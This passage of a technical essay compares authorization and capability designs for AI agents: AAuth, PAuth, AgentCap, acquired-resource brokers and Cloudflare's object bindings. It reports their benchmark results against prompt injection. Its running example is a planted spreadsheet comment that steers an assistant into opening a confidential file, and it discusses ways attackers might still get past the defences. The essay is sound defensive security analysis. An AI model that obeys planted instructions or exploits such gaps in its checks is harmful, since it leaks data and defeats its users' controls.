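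The AAuth protocol has such a thing, called a mission. Its author, Dick Hardt, edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and thinks OAuth suits agents poorly, partly because they need access in the middle of a task to services they have never contacted before. AAuth works alongside OAuth and doesn't extend it. Agents sign every request with a key, and each person chooses a "Person Server", which represents them, asks for their consent and keeps a log of each mission.

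In the budget example, the assistant would propose a mission to the employee's Person Server to summarize budget.xlsx and mail the summary to one colleague. In version 02 of the draft, a mission could not change once approved, and a hash of its text identified it. The assistant would send a reference to the mission with each call, and the tokens for both servers would carry the same reference. The Person Server could stop the job by revoking the mission and would then refuse further token requests, but tokens it had already issued would work until they expired.

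Whether the mission restrains the assistant depends on how the document server uses AAuth. The protocol has four modes, which Zagidulin and Caballero rate differently.

| Mode | How the document server decides | Resistant to confused deputies, according to Zagidulin and Caballero |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | It verifies the agent's signature and applies its own access rules | No |
| Resource-managed | It handles authorization itself and may give the agent a token | Yes |
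| Asserted by the Person Server | It states what access the call needs, and the Person Server obtains consent and issues a token | Yes |
| Federated | Its own access server issues the token after dealing with the Person Server | Yes |

In the identity-based mode, the agent has whatever access the document server allows it. This is again ambient authority, but it improves on API keys because nobody can reuse a copied signature for another request. In the other three modes, the server states the required access as a resource and a scope, and the token carries both.

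The three "yes" verdicts hold only if that statement is narrow. If the resource is the whole document server and the scope is `files:read`, a token issued for budget.xlsx also lets the assistant open layoffs.docx, and the assistant has no reason to contact the Person Server first. An optional field added in version 10 restricts a token to one account at a service. That would help an accountant with many clients, but it doesn't limit the token to one file within an account.

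When the assistant does need a new token, the Person Server can compare the request with the mission and refuse, but the draft doesn't specify how to compare them. If the mission is written in ordinary prose, the Person Server has to judge whether reading layoffs.docx is part of summarizing the budget. A carelessly written rule could get that wrong, and so could a model that has read the same planted comment. Hardt defends this discretion as more flexible than a fixed rule. When one agent calls another, the second agent's access doesn't have to be a subset of the first's, because the Person Server evaluates each step against the mission.

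AAuth is still an Internet-Draft by a single author, and its name and structure have changed more than once. Zagidulin and Caballero assessed version 10, dated 6 August 2026.

### Deriving the grants from the user's request

Sharma and colleagues go further and treat the user's request as the grant. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and software sends it to every server involved. Each server works out for itself which calls a faithful agent would make, accepts those, and refers any others to the user.

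On the server, a language model first translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python, without loops. If the program doesn't fit the restrictions after two more attempts, the server authorizes nothing. Ordinary code then extracts, for each tool, the parts of the program that determine how it should be called. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. In their banking example, the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit-card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase's slice amounts to the following:

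```
let bal = Citi.getBalance(user)
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer(user, citi_account, bal / 4)
```

Chase can't rely on the agent to report the balance accurately, so Citi returns the $1,200 figure in a signed "envelope" that also records where the figure came from. The agent has to attach this envelope to its call to Chase. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and accepts a transfer of $300. If the agent asks to transfer $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

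To test PAuth, the researchers built AuthBench from AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks for security research, and added shopping tasks. AuthBench has 100 tasks and 634 hostile calls, which change an amount or a recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. Many of the original tasks were vague or referred the agent to a file for its instructions, so the researchers also wrote fully specified versions.

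| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Hostile calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same in AgentDojo's own software and in OpenClaw, an agent program that contacted the five sets of tools as separate MCP servers. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models tested on parts of the benchmark also made no errors. Each server has to translate a task once, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the kind of task. The savings in attention could be considerable, since 44 of the tasks need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five.

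These results are strong, but they answer a narrow question. The same people built the system, rewrote the tasks and wrote the hostile calls, and every hostile call departed from its task in a way that an exact comparison should catch. When PAuth "stops" a call, it asks the user, so someone who approves every prompt would let the call through. The study also assumes that tasks are unambiguous, which leaves out the harder cases where a request has two reasonable readings. If the server's model and the agent's model misread an instruction in the same way, the server will accept the mistaken call.

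PAuth also cannot automatically approve text that a model writes. In the budget job, the document server can derive `read_file("budget.xlsx")` from the employee's request, and it would ask the employee to approve a call for layoffs.docx. The mail server can derive the colleague's address but not the message, which is a summary that a model has yet to write. PAuth represents anything a model produces as a value that no actual value can match, so the mail server would ask the employee to approve the message. This is reasonable for one email, and it would catch a falsified summary if the employee read it carefully. For an agent that mostly writes text for other people, it would bring back the constant prompts that PAuth was designed to remove.

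PAuth also lets every participating server read the whole task, so the mail server would learn that the employee is working on budget.xlsx. Sharma and colleagues say this can't be avoided, because a server can't check an agent's actions against a task it hasn't received. PAuth is a research prototype, and servers would have to adopt it or sit behind a trusted proxy that did.

### Property A, Property D and Property G

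The table compares the designs within a single server on three of Miller and colleagues' properties: A (no designation without authority), D (no ambient authority) and G (dynamic resource creation).

| Design | Status | A | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Standard since 2023 | No | Yes, with one token per file | Yes |
| AuthZEN with COAZ-MCP | API final, mappings at Draft 1 | No | No | Yes |
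| SEP-2848 | Experimental draft | No | No | Yes |
| Transaction challenge | Individual draft | No | Yes, for calls the server challenges | Yes |
| AAuth, identity-based | Individual draft | No | No | Depends on the server's own rules |
| AAuth, other modes | Individual draft | No | Yes, between tokens | Only if the new resource has its own scope or account |
| PAuth | Research prototype | No | Partly, since each call identifies its task | Yes, for resources the task identifies |

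Most of these designs have Property G (dynamic resource creation), because a Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) entry or a rule at a policy decision point can apply to a single new file. Fixed lists of scopes lack this property.

Property D depends heavily on how the client behaves. If a client combines access to 50 files in one RAR token, a planted instruction can direct the model to any of them. Separate tokens help only if the client's code limits each step of the job to the token for that step. The transaction challenge relies less on the client because its token works only for the call that the server described.

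None of the designs has Property A, and two of them couldn't work with it, because a transaction challenge and an approval under SEP-2848 both begin when the assistant names something it doesn't yet have authority to use. Capability systems also need a way to ask for new access. They use a trusted program such as a powerbox, which lets the user choose a file and then hands over a reference to it. In the MCP designs, the model names the resource first, and the employee or a policy then decides whether to approve it.

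## Capability designs built for agent tools

Several recent systems are described as giving agents capabilities. Some issue a signed permit that travels with a call to a named resource. Others give the agent's code an object whose methods it can call. The difference matters because Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem let the compiler work without handling file names.

### A permit for every call

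Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a layer they built between an agent and its MCP servers. No tool call reaches a server without a permit. A developer writes the rules for issuing permits beforehand, and a rule for the document server might look like this:

```
grant read_file {
  action: read
  resource: "documents/files"
  intent: [summarize_document]
  trust: >= 0.5
  ttl: 30s
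  budget: 1
  bound_params: [file]
}
```

When the model wants to open the budget file, the system works as follows.

1. The model proposes a call to `read_file` with the argument `budget.xlsx`. It also declares an intent from a fixed list, here `summarize_document`.

2. AgentCap's wrapper, which the agent uses in place of the MCP server, sends the proposal to a policy engine. The engine checks that the agent isn't locked out, that the tool is in the catalog, and that the sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source. It also checks the intent, the agent's trust score, whether the agent already holds any permits this one depends on, and whether the new permit would complete a forbidden combination.

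3. If the proposal passes every check, the engine signs a token. The token lists the agent, session, action, resource and intent, along with an expiry time and the number of calls it allows.

4. A separate gateway verifies the signature, expiry and remaining calls, and checks that nobody has revoked the token. It also compares the agent, action and resource with the call. Only then does it forward the call to the document server.

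The declared intent is weak evidence because the model supplies it. The check on the source of the arguments is much stronger. The line `bound_params: [file]` marks the file name as sensitive. The policy's author labels the employee's request as trusted and the free text inside documents as untrusted, and AgentCap records where each value came from. If a comment in budget.xlsx leads the model to request layoffs.docx, the engine finds that name only in untrusted text and refuses the call. A policy decision point that checked only the employee's rights would have approved it.

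The check also blocks some legitimate requests. If the employee asks for a summary of budget.xlsx and every file it mentions, the engine will block the other files unless the policy treats file names found in spreadsheets as trusted. The check may also sometimes be too lenient, because a value passes if trusted text independently contains it. An employee who writes "don't open layoffs.docx" might therefore make that name acceptable.

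### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 versions with planted instructions, and on InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacked cases. They ran each model once with AgentCap and once without it.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
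|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the reductions were 11.7 and 5.9 points. Progent, an earlier system in which the model itself generates the policy, let more attacks through than AgentCap on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it also completed fewer tasks under attack (59.64%, against AgentCap's 74.88%), because its policies often blocked legitimate arguments that they didn't cover.

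The delay is negligible. Issuing a permit took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying one took 79.9.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only had to make the model write something, so they needed no tool call. Others used arguments that the policy didn't mark as sensitive, or arrived through unlabeled fields.

These are large improvements, but the researchers wrote each policy from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions. They froze the policies before testing and included no rules against particular attacks, so the comparison is fair. However, a company's policy author won't have a list of everything employees will ask for. The attacks were also the same with and without AgentCap, so the results show little about how AgentCap would handle an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might exploit the trust score, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with each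 refusal. Three refused calls lower it to 0.274 and lock the agent out, so a spreadsheet comment that provokes those refusals could stop the whole job.

### Whether the permit is a capability

AgentCap's token is unforgeable, short-lived, and valid only for one agent in one session. But the model names a resource before having any authority over it, and the engine then identifies the requester and issues a matching token. Because the model doesn't select which authority to use, the authority remains ambient for the model.

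AgentCap might still allow the failure in Hardy's compiler example. The customer supplied the name (SYSX)BILL, and AgentCap would presumably treat the customer's request as the trusted task. The compiler also had a license to write to that file. An engine with ordinary rules might therefore have issued the permit.

The token's resource field can also be broad. In the rule above, it covers all the documents, and the token has no field for the file name, so the wrapper must make sure it sends the same arguments the engine checked. A sub-agent's token must keep the parent's action and resource, so delegation can reduce only its lifetime, number of calls and remaining delegation depth. The holder of a macaroon, by contrast, can narrow it to one file.

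In a smaller test, a comparison system with only time and call limits allowed eight calls before reaching its limits. AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. This suggests that the protection comes mainly from the engine's rules, which a policy decision point could apply without issuing tokens. AgentCap works well for per-call grants, but calling them capabilities adds little.

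### Resources that an agent acquires

AgentCap's rules cover tools and resources that a developer knew about in advance. But suppose the assistant saves its summary as a new document, and the document server returns a link that lets anyone edit it. The employee authorized the save but not a link with that much authority.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for cloud machines, accounts, credentials and new agents. In its main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment and delivery are in order, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor that checks only the transaction can't reliably catch this, because resources with different powers can have identical transaction records.

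One design puts everything the agent acquires into quarantine. A broker, a trusted program between the agent and the provider, receives each resource and checks the provider's records to determine what the resource can actually do. If that fits the limits for the task, the broker gives the agent an opaque handle and keeps the real credential. Each later use requires a single-use permit, and the broker checks the current limits again when the action takes effect.

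The limits can depend on everything the agent already has. For example, a rule might allow it to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. If the limit is one active helper, four accounts count as four helpers even if they are free and under different names. A refunded credential still counts toward the limit for as long as it works.

Zhu and Wang built a reference version, which accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. MCP client software from Codex and Gemini completed all 54 test calls. In another 18 cases involving Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang chose these cases and fixed the calls beforehand, so the tests show that the software follows its rules. They don't measure how well it contains a model that an attacker has misled,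 and they give no attack rate comparable to AgentCap's.

Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, but the proofs depend on eleven assumptions. One is that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker. If a provider can only give the raw credential directly to the agent, the design doesn't apply.

The broker satisfies Property G (new resources can appear with their own permissions) because each acquired resource gets its own decision and handle. A handle that leads to one resource through a broker resembles an object capability with a forwarder in front of it, but it isn't quite the same, because the agent may still name a target within the resource separately, and the central monitor decides whether the handle works for that target.

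### A capability on paper

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define an MCP capability as a list of five items: a tool, its permitted parameters, a type of operation, a lifetime and a signature. For the budget file, it might be:

```
(read_file, file = budget.xlsx, read, 5 minutes, signature)
```

Before each call, a checking layer verifies that the agent has a valid, unexpired capability for the tool and that the capability permits the call's arguments and type of operation. A capability can grant exactly the access the job needs, and a new file can have a new capability.

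As written, though, the layer only checks whether the agent's set contains a suitable capability, and the agent doesn't have to specify which one it is using. This is the "capabilities as rows" model, which lacks Property D (no ambient authority). An agent with capabilities for both budget.xlsx and layoffs.docx could follow a planted instruction to open layoffs.docx, and the layer would allow it because the set contains a matching capability.

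Acharya and Gupta add rules about which tool may follow another, because an attacker can combine individually harmless tools to cause harm. Their example is a tool that reads files followed by one that sends email. But the employee asked for that same combination, so a rule that blocked the leak would also block the summary.

Nobody has implemented the framework. Acharya and Gupta estimate that it covers 91% of known kinds of attack, based only on matching 21 of the 23 kinds on their own list to a planned defense.

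### Code that receives an object

Cloudflare runs a platform on which developers host small programs called Workers. A Worker reaches private resources through bindings, which are live objects that the platform places in its environment. In 2024, Cloudflare illustrated the benefit with a social media site that fetches a profile picture from any address the user supplies. On an ordinary server, an attacker can supply the address of an internal login service and get that service's reply back as a picture. This is the same kind of attack as in Hardy's compiler story, with a web address instead of a file name. With bindings, no address leads to the login service, because the program can reach it only by calling the object `env.AUTH_SERVICE`. The exception was Workers placed in front of an existing web server, which remained vulnerable.

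Cloudflare wrote at the time that bindings "cannot really be called object capabilities", because one Worker could not pass a binding to another. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) presents a protocol that can pass objects. When a program sends an object to another machine, the recipient gets a stub, a local stand-in whose methods run on the original object. Each side of the connection keeps a numbered table of the objects it has shared, much like Unix file descriptors, and the numbers identify those objects only on that connection. Cap'n Web was still experimental at its release, but its designer, Kenton Varda, told a capability mailing list in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (2025) that the Workers platform had long had a version of the same system built in.

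Agents can use these objects if they write programs instead of individual tool calls. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, describe running such programs in a sandbox with no internet access, where the only way out is through the objects the sandbox receives. In the budget job, the company's own code would create two objects and hand them over:

```js
// The company's code, outside the sandbox
let budget = ctx.exports.ReadableFile({
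  props: { file: "budget.xlsx" } });
let colleague = ctx.exports.Mailbox({
  props: { address: "colleague@example.com" } });

let worker = env.LOADER.load({
  env: { BUDGET: budget, COLLEAGUE: colleague },
  globalOutbound: null,     // no internet access
  // ...and the program that the model wrote
});
```

The model would then write two short programs, one to get the text and one to send the summary:

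```js
// First program
return await env.BUDGET.read();

// Second program, after the model has read the text
await env.COLLEAGUE.send("Spending rose in the third quarter...");
```

The file name and the address stay in `props`, which the sandboxed code can't see or change. If the spreadsheet contains a comment about layoffs.docx, the model can write that name in its second program, but the program can't open that file because neither object has a method that accepts a file name. The program also can't email a stranger, because `send` takes only the message. A planted instruction could still make the summary false.

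Cloudflare's current documentation page, *Bindings*, gives a similar example of an agent that can post to only one chat room. According to the page, stubs have no global identifier and nobody can forge them.

### One object for a whole server

Code Mode doesn't produce such narrow objects by default. It converts each connected MCP server into functions that take the same arguments as the server's tools. The model's program could therefore call something like `read_file({file: "budget.xlsx"})`, or call the same function with "layoffs.docx". The sandbox hides the access token, so the program can't leak it, and blocks access to servers that aren't connected. But within the document server, the file name is again separate from the authority to read the file.

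A developer has to write the `ReadableFile` and `Mailbox` objects by hand. Varda, Pai and Gupta argue in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that this is easier than filtering an agent's web requests, because a filter has to interpret every detail of every request before allowing or blocking it. Their argument is convincing for a service with a few important operations, but writing the objects for a service with hundreds would be a lot of work.

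The design also depends on the sandbox. Cloudflare uses isolates, which are separate instances of Chrome's JavaScript engine. They start in a few milliseconds, which Varda and colleagues report is about 100 times faster than containers. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in this engine than in the software that separates virtual machines, so Cloudflare adds further layers of protection. They also report that Code Mode can use 81% fewer tokens (here, units of model text), but they give no attack results to compare with AgentCap's.

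*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, another object-capability system, for agents that write Scala code. Scala's type system tracks which capabilities a piece of code uses, which helps keep the code from leaking information. It also avoids some of the awkwardness of older designs, in which programmers had to pass every capability through a long chain of function calls. The researchers tested whether language models could write programs that satisfied these types.

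### The seven properties

The table compares the designs on the seven tests from Miller and colleagues. The last column assumes a sandbox with no other way out and a separate object for each file and mailbox.

| Property | AgentCap token | Handle for an acquired resource | MCP capability tuple | One object per resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | No | Partly | No | Yes |
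| B. Dynamic subject creation | Yes, where the policy allows delegation | Yes, within the task's limits | Unspecified | Yes, for code that has the loader |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Partly | No, the broker manages it | Unspecified | Yes |
| D. No ambient authority | No | Yes, between handles | No | Yes |
| E. Composability of authorities | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes |
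| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | By policy | By policy | Unspecified | Yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Only with a new rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The object design has Property E because `BUDGET` is a program. The company could replace it with one that removes salaries before returning the text, and the agent's code wouldn't need to change. The design has Property F because code can pass a stub only by calling an object it already has. The model can't copy a stub into an email the way it could copy a macaroon.

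Cap'n Web's references, however, stop working when the connection ends or, in batch mode, when the batch ends. A signed token can be stored in a database overnight and still work with a server that has never dealt with the agent before. Both sides also have to support Cap'n Web or something like it, whereas many services already accept OAuth tokens.

### Who is responsible

In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Deville argues that object capabilities aren't enough for agents, but accepts that they stop confused deputies when whoever requests a job also passes along the permissions for it, as in Hardy's solution.

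But possession doesn't show who acted. In Deville's article, Andor Kesselman, who co-chairs the foundation's working group on agents, compares this to a car key that passes from person to person until someone crashes the car. If a company's 100 employees each use three assistants, and each assistant starts ten instances a day, the company runs 3,000 agent instances a day. If those instances share their employees' credentials, the company can't tell which one leaked a file, and it can't shut down that one alone.

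Sharing credentials causes this problem under OAuth too, and object capabilities can partly solve it. The company can give each instance its own `BUDGET` object, which records every read. Revoking one object then doesn't affect the other instances. AgentCap does something similar by logging each decision and putting the log record's identifier in the signed token.

The remedy is partial because an agent can pass its object to another agent, whose actions will then appear in the log as the first agent's. Someone also has to record which person or company is responsible for each instance. Deville is therefore right that agents need identities, but a company can use an identity to assign responsibility without using it to decide which file an agent may open.

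### When conditions change

Deville also gives an example from Nicola Gallo, another co-chair of the working group. An agent books a rental car to match a flight, and then the flight becomes unavailable. The agent now needs to cancel the car booking, but nobody could have granted permission to cancel that particular booking in advance, because it didn't exist yet. Permission to cancel any booking would be too broad.

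This is a good objection to a fixed list of permissions but a weak one to object capabilities, which can be created while a program runs. The rental service could return a booking object with a `cancel` method as soon as the agent books the car. Deville's own solution is nearly the same, except that the service issues a signed credential to cancel booking CAR-123, and only the agent that made the booking can use that credential.

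Gallo's point about recovery is stronger. If the agent crashes after booking the car, a live reference disappears with its connection, and a new instance needs some way to get it back. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a separate component that records what a program has done and manages approvals and rollback, which suggests that the references alone weren't enough for long jobs.

A grant can also remain valid after the circumstances that justified it have changed. Suppose the employee approves a correction to budget.xlsx, but a colleague edits the same figure before the assistant saves it. Revocation doesn't help, because the assistant is still allowed to write. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies an optional check in which the server stores a fingerprint of the resource's state when the request is made and refuses to act if the state has changed before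 execution. OpenPort uses scopes and policies, but a file object could make the same check inside its `write` method.

### Combining harmless permissions

Deville quotes Dmitri Zagidulin on what he calls the "patchwork problem". An agent may get read access from one source and write access from another, then combine them in a way that neither source intended. Object capabilities don't prevent this. The assistant's two objects, used as designed, let it send the colleague anything in the budget file.

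An agent identifier, which Deville presents as the missing piece, only makes it possible to see that one agent has both permissions. A policy still has to define which combinations are unacceptable. AgentCap has such rules and can check them before deployment. In a customer service policy, its analyzer found six forbidden pairs among 28 and a rule conflict that made one tool unusable. Zhu and Wang's limits can also forbid combinations. A company could enforce either kind of rule when it hands out objects, though it would again have to allow reading and mailing for the budget job.

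### Choosing what to hand over

The code sketch assumes that someone has already decided to create an object for budget.xlsx and another for one colleague's mailbox. Deville argues that nobody can predict every capability an agent will need, and that very narrow capabilities would lead to constant requests for approval.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) argue in *The Structure of Authority* that it becomes clear how much authority is adequate only when a user picks a file or one program calls another. Choosing a file can therefore also grant access to it, as with a powerbox. If the employee selects budget.xlsx in a file window and the colleague in an address field, the company's code can create both objects from those two clicks. The employee sees no separate permission prompt, and the assistant gets only those two objects.

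This works less well when the employee types "summarize the budget and send it to Sam". A program must then work out which file and which Sam the employee means, and it needs broad access to do so, so it is a deputy too. The company can reduce the risk by resolving both names before any model reads the spreadsheet, so that text planted in it can't affect the choice. In the GitHub demonstration, the user named the public repository at the start, so the same approach would have blocked access to the private ones.

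Jobs that turn out to need more access after they start remain difficult, as they are for Rich Authorization Requests. When the list of files comes from the spreadsheet, the employee can approve the list after the assistant has read that first file. Alternatively, the employee can grant access to a whole folder at the start and accept the risk that a planted comment could direct the assistant to anything in it.
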